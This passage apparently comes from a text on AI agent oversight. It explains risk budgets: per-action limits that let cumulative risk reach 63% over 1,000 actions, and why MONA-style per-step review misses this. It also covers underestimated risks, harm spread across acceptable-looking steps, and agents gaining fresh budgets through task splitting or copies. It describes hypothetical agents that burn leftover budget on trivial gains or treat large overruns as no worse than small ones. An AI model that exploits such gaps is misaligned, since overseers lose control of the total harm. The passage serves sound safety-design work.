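A narrower bracket would prevent the gamble in the example. If the assistant judged each answer by its true average and ignored how much satisfaction was left, it would compare 7 with 4.5 and give the moderate answer. This works as long as the score for each action includes all the harm it does to the principal.

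However, the assistant would ignore the limit even when it mattered. With a score of 10 and a long conversation ahead, it would still give the moderate answer and take a 10% chance of ending the conversation immediately. It could have first asked questions until the user was satisfied enough to tolerate one bad answer. An assistant that planned ahead and counted the full −100 would avoid both mistakes, but its developer would have to include losses that occur after its run ends.

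### Small risks over a long task

Judging actions one at a time creates the opposite danger when each carries a small risk. Suppose an agent accepts any action with at most a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. If it takes 1,000 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The chance is about 9.5% after 100 actions and over 99% after 5,000. MONA wouldn't prevent this if the overseer applied the same limit to each action, because all 1,000 actions would pass.

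The 63% figure assumes the risks are independent. If they all came from one mistaken assumption, so that either every action caused harm or none did, the total chance of harm would be only 0.1%. If no two of the harms could happen together, it would be 100%. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore a very poor guide to the risk of the whole task.

A risk budget sets a limit for the whole task instead. The agent keeps a running total of the estimated risk of its actions and refuses any action that would push the total over the limit. The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the overall risk stays within the limit even if nobody knows how the risks are related, provided the estimates are right.

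An agent with a risk budget of 1% for 1,000 actions doesn't have to divide it equally. Suppose it is moving a company's records to a new system. It takes 990 routine actions with a risk of 0.0002% each and makes 10 deletions with a risk of 0.08% each. The total is just under 1%, so the task fits the budget. Limiting each action to an equal share of the budget, 0.001%, would have blocked every deletion. A limit of 0.1% per action would have allowed a thousand such deletions, with about a 55% chance of serious harm.

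The owner could also charge the agent a price for each unit of risk, as with the modules that shared computing time. This discourages the agent from using up its remaining budget on trivial gains near the end of a task. Without a price, an agent with 0.5% left might use it all to save a minute on the final step.

Running out of budget early can also be dangerous, because the agent may have to stop halfway. If it has deleted the old records but not yet checked the new ones, the company may be worse off than if the agent had never started. The agent should therefore reserve part of the budget for stopping safely. If the only penalty for exceeding the budget is that the task ends, the agent may also behave like the assistant in its final round and treat a large overrun as no worse than a small one.

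A risk budget depends on accurate estimates, and it is very hard to check whether an action's risk is 0.001% or 0.01%. If the agent underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, a task that seems to have a 1% chance of causing serious harm actually has a nearly 10% chance. Testing can't easily reveal the error, since even at the higher rate only one action in 10,000 would cause harm.

Harm can also be spread over steps that each look acceptable, so an overseer needs to review an agent's actions both individually and in combination. The combined review has to cover every run and copy that contributes to the same total. Suppose ten copies each have a separate risk budget that allows a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If they all use their full budgets and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 9.6%. Total risk grows in the same way if an agent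 gets a new budget whenever someone divides its work into smaller tasks.
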